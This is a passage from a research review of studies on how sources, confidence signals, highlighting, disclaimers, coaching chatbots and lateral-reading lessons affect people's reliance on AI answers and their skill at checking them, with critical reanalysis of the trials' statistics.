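Discernment starts below zero because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its correct ones. Explanations made people accept more answers, both correct and wrong. Sources made them accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, a statistically significant difference.

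Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When a wrong answer came with sources, participants reached the right answer 37% of the time if they opened one and 24% of the time if they didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may already have been more careful. The links were real and mostly accurate, which readers can't assume elsewhere.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, Theta answered "yes" but then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Because the contradictions arose naturally, and only in these three wrong answers, the experiment can't show whether a contradiction would also make people reject a correct answer.

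The best combination depends on how accurate the system is. If *a* is the share of answers that are correct, then people's own accuracy is:

sources only: 73.4*a* + 31.8(1 − *a*)

sources and explanation: 79.9*a* + 23.1(1 − *a*)

People would be right equally often with and without explanations if the system's accuracy, *a*, were about 57%. With a more accurate system, adding explanations would help people be right more often overall, although they would miss more of the system's errors. This assumes that they would react to a better system as they did to Theta.

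Participants could also write a follow-up question after seeing Theta's first answer, but they never saw a reply. When Theta was wrong, they wrote one 65% of the time if the answer had neither sources nor an explanation, but only 26% of the time if it had both. Kim and colleagues categorized 200 of these questions. Most (61%) asked about related content, such as the best time of year to dive at a sunken city. Another 17.5% asked for sources, 14.5% expressed doubt or disagreement, and only 1.5% pointed out a contradiction. An answer that looks complete may therefore discourage questions that would expose a mistake.

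### Doubt in words

The simplest way to show doubt is to put it in the answer. A developer can have the model estimate how likely it is to be right and report this as a phrase, such as "I'm not sure, but magnesium may help", or as a percentage, such as "85% confident". The percentage is well calibrated if answers labeled "85% confident" are right about 85% of the time.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They relied on 68% of answers that began "I would answer it's", which states no level of confidence, but only 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's". *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced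 reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

Phrases that express doubt help only if the model uses them more often when it is wrong. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) found that how five commercial models expressed uncertainty depended heavily on the conversation and the subject. If a chatbot hedges every health answer in the same way, users can't tell which ones to doubt.

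People disagree about what confidence percentages mean, even though the numbers look exact. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought a very confident chatbot had already checked its answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

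Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 Americans one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. In most groups, the answer came with a signal of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. The researchers detected no difference in the signal's effect between correct and wrong answers. People therefore respond slightly to such signals, and a badly calibrated one would mislead them.

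### Highlighted passages

Highlighting can show which part of an answer is doubtful. The usual method relies on the probability that a language model gives to each piece of text as it generates it. Villavicencio and colleagues average the logarithms of these probabilities across the pieces of a word, convert the result back to a probability and subtract it from 1. If a model builds a word from three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the uncertainty is:

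1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/3) = 0.29

The user sees a red background that gets darker as the uncertainty rises.

This score reflects how probable the model found a word, which can have little to do with whether the claim is true. If "modestly" and "slightly" would both fit a sentence about magnesium, the model may give each a middling probability, and whichever word it picks will turn red even though either would be right. A common myth can get no highlighting because it appears so often in the model's training data.

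In an early test of AI search, colour-coded highlighting based on confidence substantially increased how often people spotted wrong information and left most other measures unchanged. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, had people compare cars by the ratio of cargo space to length. The AI tended to give the wrong cargo space for one car because it confused the figures for seats up and seats down. This is probably close to the best case for highlighting, because the mistake was a single number that people could look up again.

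Results were worse with harder questions. Villavicencio and colleagues asked 192 people without medical jobs to judge an AI's answers to eight difficult medical questions. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw words highlighted as uncertain agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% of people who saw no sign of uncertainty. Some participants said the highlights guided them to what needed checking, but the people who saw highlights were no more accurate. The researchers deliberately kept the model's poor estimates of its own uncertainty to reflect what such methods could do at the time.

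A second AI can estimate confidence instead, but it may not separate right from wrong much better. In *HoT* (2025), an AI judge rated highlighted passages in other models' answers. It gave low confidence to 13.8% of passages in wrong answers and 6.0% of those in correct ones. If one answer in ten were wrong and all answers had the same number of highlighted passages, about four in five low-confidence warnings would be on passages in correct answers. The judge also gave high confidence to 73% of the passages in wrong answers.

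### Comparing several answers

A system can also estimate uncertainty by asking a model the same question several times and measuring how closely the answers agree in meaning. The interface can show the answers side by side or warn the user that they conflict. If six of ten answers recommend magnesium for sleep and four say the evidence is too weak, the user learns that she could have received a different answer.

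Agreement among a model's repeated answers is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because the model can make the same mistake every time. In AI search, all the answers may come from the same unreliable page. Comparing answers can also raise false alarms when they differ only in emphasis or detail.

In Kim and colleagues' study of 16 ChatGPT users, one participant had to work out whether Tesla's first car came out before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and then to 2006, so the participant asked about each fact separately and reached the right answer. Other participants became more confident when ChatGPT repeated itself, which is a danger if the answer is wrong.

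Few people make such comparisons unprompted. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users and found that two of the least common ways to check an answer were comparing several chatbots and asking a chatbot how confident it was. An interface that ran the comparison automatically would reach more people, but it would have to generate several answers to each question.

### "Can make mistakes"

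Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. The notice is the same on every answer, so it doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. It can help only by making people more careful.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the warning on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three ambiguous cases, then read advice, attributed to ChatGPT, supporting the other diagnosis. They switched diagnoses 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. Because they rarely followed the advice even without the warning, it had little room to make them more cautious. Each case fitted both diagnoses, so the trial couldn't measure whether the students rejected good or bad advice.

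In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested a disclaimer on AI advice. They gave 400 people two reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and asked them to estimate the number of beans or sweets in two photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was randomly good or bad, and answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information". This group became better at telling good advice from bad on the LSAT questions, but not on the jar estimates.

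The LSAT result is encouraging because the question contained all the evidence needed to judge the advice, so a reader who paused could find the flaw. The woman asking about magnesium can't check its safety by rereading the answer. Bo and colleagues also expect people to eventually stop noticing a permanent warning, but their study was too short to test this, as the median participant finished in under ten minutes.

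### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing an interface to interrupt quick judgements so that people have to reason about a decision. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" can stop a professional from settling on the first explanation. In AI tools, designers can delay the advice or ask users for their own answer first.

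Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with ordinary AI explanations, but people tended to find the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

Bo and colleagues found similar drawbacks. The disclaimer, the highlighting and the version that withheld the final answer all lowered people's ratings of how helpful the advice was. Highlighting also lowered ratings of the advice's accuracy and made it take longer to read. Withholding the answer took longer still, and nearly doubled the relative time people spent on the advice about the jars. The disclaimer added the least time and had the clearest benefit, so more time doesn't necessarily mean better judgement.

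A light prompt to reflect may have little effect. In one comparison, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that asking people to rate their trust in an AI assistant hardly changed their decisions. Overreliance was 35% with the question and 37% without it. Underreliance, or rejecting correct advice, was 41% with the question and 42% without it.

### Counterarguments and critical questions

An AI can give people something specific to think about by arguing against its own answer. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) tested this on fact-checking by showing people explanations of why a claim might be true and why it might be false. Seeing both sides reduced overreliance when the AI was wrong, compared with seeing a one-sided explanation. But it made people less accurate when the one-sided explanation was right, perhaps because a fluent case for the wrong side could also persuade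 them. Kim and colleagues note that the study was small, with 16 people in each condition.

One of the displays that Villavicencio and colleagues tested was more elaborate. It broke the AI's answer into a central claim and a map of arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty score. People who saw it were less confident in their own answers, but they also checked less. They followed links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% among people shown no uncertainty display, and ran fewer web searches. They seem to have treated the map as a substitute for outside evidence, although the same model had generated both the arguments and the scores.

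Critical questions shown beside an answer could avoid this problem, because a question doesn't supply a second verdict. Next to the claim that magnesium helps people sleep, an interface might show "Who took part in the trials?" and "Is it safe with your other medicines?" The reader would still have to look for the answers. The questions would also need to be specific to the claim, since a generic "Is this reliable?" adds little to a disclaimer.

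Critical questions have less evidence behind them than counterarguments do. Bink's reflective prompts did not significantly improve people's answers. Kim and colleagues had their 16 participants repeat the tasks with a list of suggested follow-ups, including "Explain why your answer may be wrong". In 44 of 47 tasks people submitted the same answer as before, and their confidence rose more than twice as often as it fell. But the participants put their questions back to ChatGPT, which is a weaker test of critical questions than having people pursue them in an independent source.

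### Whether doubt spreads to correct answers

The main objection to all these designs is that they may lower trust in correct answers as much as in wrong ones. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people with more general trust in a chatbot did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong.

Three of the experiments reported people's responses to good and bad answers separately. The table shows how each feature changed acceptance, in percentage points, compared with the same answers without it. The figures from Bo and colleagues cover only LSAT questions where the advice differed from a person's first answer.

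| Feature | Experiment | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Kim and colleagues | +6.2 | −10.0 | +16.2 |
| Explanation | Kim and colleagues | +11.0 | +4.6 | +6.4 |
| Disclaimer | Bo and colleagues | +5 | −12 | +17 |
| Highlighted words | Bo and colleagues | −14 | −18 | +4 |
| Highlighted words | Villavicencio and colleagues | +5.9 | +5.6 | +0.3 |
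| One score for the whole answer | Villavicencio and colleagues | −6.1 | +3.4 | −9.5 |
| Map of arguments with scores | Villavicencio and colleagues | −0.7 | +0.2 | −0.9 |

The objection is largely right about highlighted words. Highlighting made people more suspicious of both good and bad advice in one experiment, and more accepting of both in the other. The objection doesn't hold for sources or for the disclaimer on the LSAT questions. Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance. Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant difference in how any of their displays affected correct and wrong answers, and the 14-point fall in following good advice was not significant either.

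A simple formula shows why so many signals disappoint. Let *h* be the share of wrong answers that carry a warning, *f* the share of correct answers that carry one, and *d* the number of points by which a warning lowers acceptance. If people react to it in the same way on both kinds of answer, then:

change in discernment = *d* × (*h* − *f*)

Warren and colleagues assigned their labels regardless of accuracy, so *h* and *f* were equal and the labels couldn't help. They are also equal for a permanent disclaimer, so any benefit has to come from what people do after reading it. With the AI judge's ratings in *HoT*, *h* − *f* is 13.8% − 6.0%, or 7.8 points. Discernment would rise by only that much even if readers had accepted every passage before and now rejected all those with low confidence. This limit doesn't apply to sources, because people can use them to find out whether a particular answer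 is wrong.

About half of the AI's answers in these experiments were deliberately wrong, which makes designs that encourage suspicion look more effective than they would with a more accurate system. Suppose instead that 5 of every 100 pieces of advice are bad and people respond to highlighting as they did on the LSAT questions. They would follow about one fewer piece of bad advice (5 × 0.18 = 0.9) and ignore about 13 more pieces of good advice (95 × 0.14 = 13.3). The two effects would balance only if 44% of the advice were bad. An interface for a mostly reliable system would do less harm if it warned people only when it detected a specific problem, such as a contradiction within the answer or between the answer and a page it cites.

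## Assistants that coach instead of answering

Warnings and highlights leave the AI's answer in place and prompt users to treat it with care. A coaching assistant helps users investigate the question for themselves, usually by asking them questions, an approach often called Socratic. Coaching is meant as a boost to users' own skills, but most people come to a search system for an answer, which a coach delays or withholds.

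### A trial of a coaching chatbot

Bink and colleagues tested such a chatbot in a randomised trial with 261 people. Each participant looked up one medical question and then answered it yes or no. The questions were whether antioxidants help female subfertility, whether melatonin helps with jet lag, and whether traction (stretching the spine) helps low back pain. According to Cochrane reviews, which summarise the evidence from clinical trials, only melatonin works.

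One group used an ordinary page of ten links, and another saw the links with an AI overview above them. A third group had the links, the overview and a chatbot that introduced itself as a "Digital Literacy Copilot". The researchers had instructed the model behind the overview to give the wrong answer whenever someone tried to get a direct answer to the medical question. The chatbot was given instructions based on lateral reading and SIFT, and was instructed not to answer the question itself. It had access only to what people typed into the chat, not to their queries, clicks or results.

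| | Links | Links and wrong overview | Links, wrong overview and coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88 | 81 | 92 |
| Answered correctly | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Results opened per person | 1.70 | 1.21 | 0.69 |
| Queries per person | 1.17 | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| Confidence in the answer, out of 7 | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |

The wrong overview clearly lowered the share of correct answers, by about 23 percentage points. The coached group scored between the other two, and the trial was inconclusive on whether the coach helped.

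### Did coaching undo the harm?

Bink and colleagues write that the coached group "matched baseline levels" of accuracy despite seeing the same wrong overview, and suggest that the coaching may have helped people resist it. Their results give little support to this reading. After adjusting for the question and for people's familiarity with it, the coached group's odds of answering correctly were about half those of the links group (an odds ratio of 0.49, p = .043). That p-value is below the usual threshold of .05 but above the stricter .0125 that the researchers had set because they were testing four hypotheses. Missing the stricter threshold doesn't show that the two groups were equally accurate. The rough 95% confidence interval for the 14-point gap runs from 28 points worse than links alone to about level with them.

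Comparing the coached group with the overview group is a fairer test of the coach, since only the chatbot differed between those two pages. The coached group did 9 points better, but the interval runs from 6 points worse to 24 points better. A trial would need about 480 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

Two other findings are weaker than the researchers imply. They suggest that coached people's lower confidence may reflect a more accurate view of their knowledge, but the difference in confidence was not significant. They also write that longer conversations were associated with more correct answers, but this wasn't significant either (p = .105), and the analysis excluded people who stopped after one exchange, most of whom had asked for the answer and been refused.

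### Chatting in place of reading

The coach's clearest effect was to reduce reading. In the coached group, 42% opened any result, compared with 64% of people who had the same page without the chatbot. The paper reports no significant difference in the number of results people viewed, but its averages (2.00, 1.88 and 1.62) exclude everyone who opened none. With those people included, the coached group opened fewer than half as many results as the links group.

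The time people spent with the chatbot is the most likely explanation. All but three of the 92 coached people used it, and nearly all of them did so before searching. They averaged about five exchanges over three minutes, in a study the researchers had expected to take seven minutes. Many then seem to have answered from the snippets on the results page.

This seems to hurt accuracy, because 62.0% of the people who opened a result answered correctly, compared with 40.0% of those who didn't. But people chose whether to open results, and those who did may already have been more careful. The comparison also combines the three groups, and the group that opened the most results had no wrong overview to mislead it. Combining the groups would have produced about 4 points of the 22-point gap even if opening a result had made no difference within any group.

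Which results people opened also mattered. Snippets that only supported a treatment were about twice as common as snippets that only opposed it. Bink and colleagues found that 56% of first clicks after a query went to a purely supportive snippet and 2% to a purely opposing one. Someone checking whether traction works could therefore have compared several results, as a coach might advise, and found that they agreed on the wrong answer. Only 33% of people were right about traction and 42% about antioxidants, both worse than guessing, compared with 89% about melatonin.

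### Reflection and frustration

Many participants took the coaching seriously. One said, "It made me think rather than just searching without thinking", and another called it "active learning". In the chat, people described researching a publisher separately, comparing several sites and putting exact phrases in quotation marks. One added "UK" to a query after the chatbot's advice. The chats also contained mistakes, such as treating a secure HTTPS address as a sign that a site is trustworthy.

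But it is much easier to describe how to check a claim than to check it, and more than half of the coached group never opened a page. A researcher who read only their conversations would have concluded that they had good information literacy.

Others were annoyed. One complained that the chatbot "asked too many questions instead of just giving me results", and another asked it to limit its sources, apparently believing it was searching in the background. A third wrote, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you".

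That last complaint is about a limit of Socratic teaching in search. A tutor can use questions to lead a student to the solution of an equation because the student can work out each step. But nobody can determine by reasoning alone whether traction relieves back pain. The evidence is in clinical trials that the user hasn't read, so questions help only if they lead her to read those trials.

### What the wrong overview can measure

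The overview was there to detect overreliance, and it did so well. But the trial doesn't show whether AI overviews help or harm people on balance, because nobody saw a correct one. Suppose that 90% of people would answer correctly after reading a correct overview. If *a* is the share of overviews that are correct, then people's accuracy is:

90*a* + 43.2(1 − *a*)

This exceeds the 65.9% for links alone once *a* is above about 49%, so under that assumption, an overview that was right half the time would leave people slightly better informed than ten links would.

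The same gap makes it harder to judge coaching. Suppose the coach's 9-point advantage on wrong overviews is real, but only 5% of overviews are wrong. Coaching would then add about half a correct answer per 100 searches (5 × 0.09 = 0.45). That benefit would disappear if coaching also made people doubt correct overviews and lowered their accuracy on the other 95 searches by half a point.

### Tips that respond to what people do

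*Seek and You Shall Find*, by the same team, replaces the conversation with short written tips that appear beside the results at particular points in the search. After the first query, for example, a tip offers ready-made searches with terms such as "systematic review". If the user opens nothing for 20 seconds, a tip about reading whole pages instead of snippets appears. A tip about comparing sources appears when the user returns from the first page.

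The researchers tested the tips on 170 people, using medical questions and no AI overview. People who saw the tips opened twice as many results (an average of 2.64, compared with 1.30) and submitted more queries (1.96, compared with 1.12), so the tips avoided the chatbot's main drawback. But accuracy was almost identical, at 73.0% with the tips and 73.2% without. The team points to gains on the harder questions, but with six questions, each had only about 14 people per group.

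People read more here and still did no better, which complicates the explanation that the chatbot failed because it took time away from reading. When most of the top results favor the same wrong answer, another page may only repeat it.

### Prompts beside an AI answer

*MetaCues* (Singh, Taneja and colleagues, 2026) keeps the AI's answers and puts coaching beside them. The system answers questions with at least five web sources, and the user takes notes in a separate panel. About every two and a half minutes, a short prompt suggests opening a source, asking a follow-up question, writing down an independent thought or considering a neglected perspective. A language model checks what the user has already done, so someone who has opened sources gets praise instead of a reminder. The researchers wrote the messages in advance because prompts generated by the model were too often poor.

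In a trial, 146 people had up to 25 minutes to research either a ban on social media for under-16s or music during school exams. The prompts did not significantly change how many sources people opened. On the social media question, for instance, people opened an average of 2.76 sources with prompts and 2.61 without. On the music question, people who saw prompts covered a wider range of ideas in their queries, but this was one of several measures and only just reached significance (p = .045). The prompts had no significant effect on the range of queries about social media, perhaps because people already had firmer views on it.

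People who saw the prompts were also more confident in their opinions afterwards. Singh and colleagues acknowledge they haven't tested whether this confidence was justified, and they have yet to analyse participants' notes and test scores. It would be a poor result for a tool meant to encourage scrutiny if people became more confident without judging any better.

### An outline, and a gauge that backfired

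Coaching can also guide people through a subject. In *Searching to Learn with Instructional Scaffolding*, Câmara, Roy and colleagues (2021) had 126 people spend at least half an hour learning about a topic such as radiocarbon dating. One version of the search engine added subtopics to people's queries without telling them. Another displayed a list of subtopics taken from the headings of a Wikipedia article, and a third added gauges to the list that filled up as people opened relevant pages. The learning score is the share of possible improvement people achieved on a self-rated vocabulary test.

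| Version | Queries per person | Learning score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 5.1 | 0.26 |
| Subtopics added to queries | 5.3 | 0.30 |
| List of subtopics | 11.1 | 0.31 |
| List with progress gauges | 11.9 | 0.24 |

The lists roughly doubled the number of queries, but the differences in learning were not significant. People with gauges opened more pages than people using ordinary search and spent less time on each (55 seconds versus 77). Câmara and colleagues suspect the people with gauges were trying to fill them. A system that rewards users for opening sources could have the same problem.

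None of the three versions withdrew its help as people learned, so the experiment didn't test scaffolding in the full sense.

### Study modes in commercial chatbots

The best-known coaching assistants are for students. OpenAI announced a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, according to Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025). It gives hints and asks questions instead of showing the full answer straight away. Google's Gemini has a similar feature called Guided Learning, as *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) describes, and Anthropic's Claude has a Learning Mode. At launch, study mode was a set of instructions given to an ordinary model, and The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Study Mode for ChatGPT* warned that this could make its behaviour inconsistent.

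Trials of these modes have had more success than trials of coaching in search. In a study of more than 300 college students, OpenAI gave a randomly chosen group access to study mode before exams in microeconomics and neuroscience. *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this group scored about 15% higher in microeconomics but found no distinguishable difference in neuroscience, where technical problems had cut into some students' study time. The control group used Google and YouTube with AI overviews switched off, so the microeconomics result could come from having an AI explain the subject, with or without coaching. Testing whether the coaching itself helped would require a third group using ordinary ChatGPT.

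In Sierra Leone, teachers used Guided Learning in half of their weekly maths lessons for eight weeks. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that this raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations in a trial with 1,763 pupils. A teacher set aside the time and led the lessons, which is very different from looking up a supplement alone at home.

Another AI tutor did worse in a trial that Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran with 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity on the course's online platform by 0.90 standard deviations. The students may have talked to the tutor instead of using the course materials, much as Bink's participants chatted instead of opening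 pages.

All of these trials measured grades or test scores. They show that an AI tutor can help people learn a subject in some settings, but not that it teaches them to judge a source, because a student can learn microeconomics from a chatbot by trusting everything it says.

### Answering first

Several of Bink's participants wanted a direct answer from the chatbot, and designers could let it answer first and coach afterwards. This would remove the main source of frustration and give the user something specific to check. The woman asking about magnesium would get her answer, then a prompt to look up whether the supplement is safe with her blood pressure tablets.

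A user may leave as soon as she has the answer. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) reports that students with unrestricted access to chatbots mainly look for direct answers and treat scaffolding as an obstacle. Immediate answers may also make people less willing to work at a problem. In experiments with 1,222 people, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that after about ten minutes of AI help with tasks such as arithmetic, people did worse without it and gave up more often than those who had never had it.

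The chatbot in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* argued with people about whether news items were real, giving its verdict and evidence together, for up to nine exchanges per item. Accuracy rose by 21% on average during these sessions, but people's unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower after four weeks than at the start. All 67 participants used the chatbot, so boredom or fatigue could explain part of the decline.

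Some people prefer to try a question before they see the answer. A participant in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) wanted the option of seeing it, "but not from the beginning". Trying first makes sense for a student practising a skill. For a medical question that the user can't work out, an early answer and a well-chosen check seem more useful, although none of these trials compared the two orders.

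### Coaching on request, and coaching that fades

One of Bink's participants wanted a coach that "sits in the background that you can call on". A coach like this wouldn't interrupt people who already know how to search or who have simple questions, but people who overestimate their skills are unlikely to call on it. Where help appears seems to affect whether people use it. Each of the triggered tips had an optional section that explained more, and between 49% and 67% of the people who saw a tip opened that section. They were taking part in a study, so everyday users would probably open fewer.

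Adaptive support could help with the same problem. In Bink's trial, one person thought the chatbot would suit beginners, while another told it, "I back myself to spot what is good and what isn't". MetaCues praised people for things they had already done, a simple adaptation that participants in its pilot studies preferred to redundant reminders. But its prompts kept to the same schedule no matter how well people searched. Singh and colleagues suggest gradually withdrawing the prompts as users gain experience, and Elsweiler observes that even advanced systems rarely do this. A single 25-minute session is too short to test that approach.

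### Giving the coach access to the search

Bink's chatbot could advise people to compare sources, but it couldn't detect when someone had opened none or when the results favoured an ineffective treatment. Users had to describe their searches to it, which took time they could have spent reading. The triggered tips were based on people's behaviour and increased reading, whereas the chatbot reduced it. The two trials also differed in other ways, including the presence of an overview, so access to behaviour may not fully explain the difference in reading.

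The tips responded to people's actions but not to the content of the pages. A coach with access to both could point out that four results repeat a seller's claim and that a systematic review further down contradicts it. For the magnesium question, it could write, "You haven't opened the hospital page, which covers blood pressure medicines". This message takes seconds to read and directs her to evidence instead of starting a conversation.

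Such a coach would partly answer the question, since it would have to judge which page deserves the user's attention. It could choose badly, and users might trust its choice as readily as they trust an overview. As a safeguard, the user would see the source's own words while making up their mind. Bink and colleagues plan to study how their tips could work alongside AI systems that answer directly, which would bring the coaching much closer to how most people now search.

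## Teaching verification routines and whether the skill lasts

A coach built into a search engine can help only that engine's users, whereas students could use a skill learned in class on any system, provided that they remember it and it still fits the way people search. Lateral reading has the strongest evidence of the routines teachers use, although most of that evidence comes from lessons about ordinary web pages.

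### Six lessons in Nebraska

The best-known trial took place in 12th-grade government classes in Lincoln, Nebraska, according to Civil Beat's *Fact Checking 101* (2025). In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues compared classes that had six lessons on evaluating online sources with classes that kept to the usual curriculum. Teachers spread the lessons, each about 50 minutes long, over three months in 2019. About 500 students took part.

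One lesson contrasts two sources. The first is the website of the Against Malaria Foundation, which can put students off with its dot-com address, plain design and prominent requests for money. Students who look beyond the site learn that it belongs to a respected charity. The second source is a tweet by Joseph Mercola, a doctor with more than 280,000 followers. A quick search shows that he sells supplements and that the US Food and Drug Administration has warned him three times about illegal claims for his products. The lesson sensibly includes a good source that looks bad, because a lesson built only on bad sources could teach students to distrust everything.

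The test had six tasks. In one, students judged a climate change website funded by fossil fuel companies. In another, they chose between a well-sourced Wikipedia entry and a personal page with a university address. Andrews (2022) reports in *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* that the trained students doubled their scores by the end of the semester but still earned half of the available points. They also improved significantly more than the control classes.

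Only two of the six tasks included a trustworthy source, so the test mostly measured whether students could find fault with a poor one. Students also took it at the end of the course, so it could not measure how much they remembered a few months later.

After reading students' answers from an earlier 441-student pilot and talking to the students' teachers, Wineburg and colleagues decided to teach fewer strategies and spend more time on lateral reading.

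### Results from 64 trials

Researchers have since tested lateral reading in several other settings. College students improved after lessons in an online nutrition course, according to *Lateral reading* (2021). In Canada, 2,278 school students completed a course called CTRL-F. *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) found that the course made them more likely to read laterally, but only 603 students were in the part of the study that matched trained classes with untrained ones.

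*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of lessons on judging sources, with 17,120 participants. The average effect was 0.42 standard deviations, so a typical trained person did better than about 66% of untrained people. For lateral reading alone, the effect was 0.55, or about 71%.

The lessons had a larger effect on how people searched (0.51) than on how they judged whether a source was credible (0.29). Similarly, people in the trial of triggered search tips opened twice as many pages but answered no more accurately.

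Results also varied widely. Fendt and colleagues expect the effect in a new study to fall between −0.33 and 1.17. If effects follow a normal distribution, roughly 13% would be below zero, so a school that adopts this kind of lesson can't assume it will work there.

Two of the paper's conclusions deserve caution. Fendt and colleagues describe lateral reading as the most effective of four approaches, but its lead over the other three combined (p = .093) is significant only under their lenient threshold of p < .10, not the usual .05. They also consider publication bias unlikely, but in one of their own checks, they estimated that 16% of all the analyses researchers ran would have produced a significant result, compared with 51% of the published ones. A gap that wide usually suggests that nonsignificant results went unpublished. Another check reduced the average effect to 0.36, which is still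 worthwhile.

Longer lessons seem to help with lateral reading in particular, by about 0.10 for every extra 100 minutes. Half of the 64 studies used lessons of 90 minutes or less. In *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)*, Caulfield writes that the best SIFT courses he has seen took about seven hours and included a lot of practice, though he has also seen strong results from two 45-minute sessions. He objects to researchers who show people a SIFT graphic for a couple of minutes and then measure the results.

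### Two weeks to three months later

Far fewer studies test people again after a delay, and those that do often find that little of the improvement remains. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, a 2026 trial with 2,666 German adults, compared a lesson on lateral reading with one on searching for evidence about a claim. Both slightly improved discernment at first, though not every gain was statistically significant. Two weeks later, the trained groups no longer differed detectably from the control group.

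Discernment had risen in all the groups, so simple forgetting doesn't explain this. The control group may have learned something from taking the first test, or the later items may have been easier. The lesson on lateral reading lowered trust in untrustworthy sources, while the lesson on searching for the claim raised trust in trustworthy ones, so a course could reasonably teach both.

In *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, Nygren and Efimova (2025) measured the effects of two interventions after three months. Swedish students had spent about half an hour on either a fact-checking workshop or a game in which players spread fake news to learn how it works, followed by a class discussion. Neither significantly improved the students' ability to judge news, and those from the workshop didn't report using digital checking tools more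 often.

Nygren and Efimova did not test students straight after the lesson, so their study can't show whether the skill faded or never developed. An earlier trial of the same workshop found an effect of 0.65 within days. Even if half of that effect had remained, this study could have missed it. Its planners calculated that 1,000 students would be enough to detect an effect of 0.33, but only 459 completed both tests.

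Other research has measured the decline directly. *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* cites one intervention whose effect fell from 0.95 to 0.28 within a week, and a media literacy lesson whose effect in the United States fell from 0.20 to 0.08. In *Rhyme or reason* (2025), a lesson based on rules of thumb beat both a traditional lesson and no lesson, but only in the short term.

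There are exceptions. *Debunking "Fake News" on Social Media* found that a brief media literacy lesson still helped people tell true from false after two weeks. In Hungary, *A prosocial fake news intervention with durable effects* combined literacy tips with an appeal to young adults' concern for their families. Its effect fell from 0.32 to 0.22 after a month, so about two-thirds remained. Having a reason to use the tips may have helped people remember them, although the trial had no group that received the tips alone.

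Reminders may help too. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* found that follow-up exercises aimed at memory made the effect of earlier training last longer. A search engine could show such reminders when someone looks up a doubtful claim, so it could be useful even if the teaching happened elsewhere.

### Short lessons about chatbots

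In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop on using chatbots. Students were taught how language models work and why they make mistakes, then practised judging prompts and answers on subjects unrelated to the later test. Two days afterwards, French students aged 13 to 15 used a chatbot to solve six science problems; 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and the students didn't know that half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

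| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Difference | 22.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The clearest change was in follow-up questions, which more than doubled. The workshop group was also about 10 points better at telling good prompts from bad ones, but this difference could be due to chance (p = .228 for the interaction). The group's higher scores are also weak evidence that the workshop helped, because the school assigned whole classes according to their timetables, nobody measured the students' science ability beforehand, and 27 students who attended the workshop missed the test.

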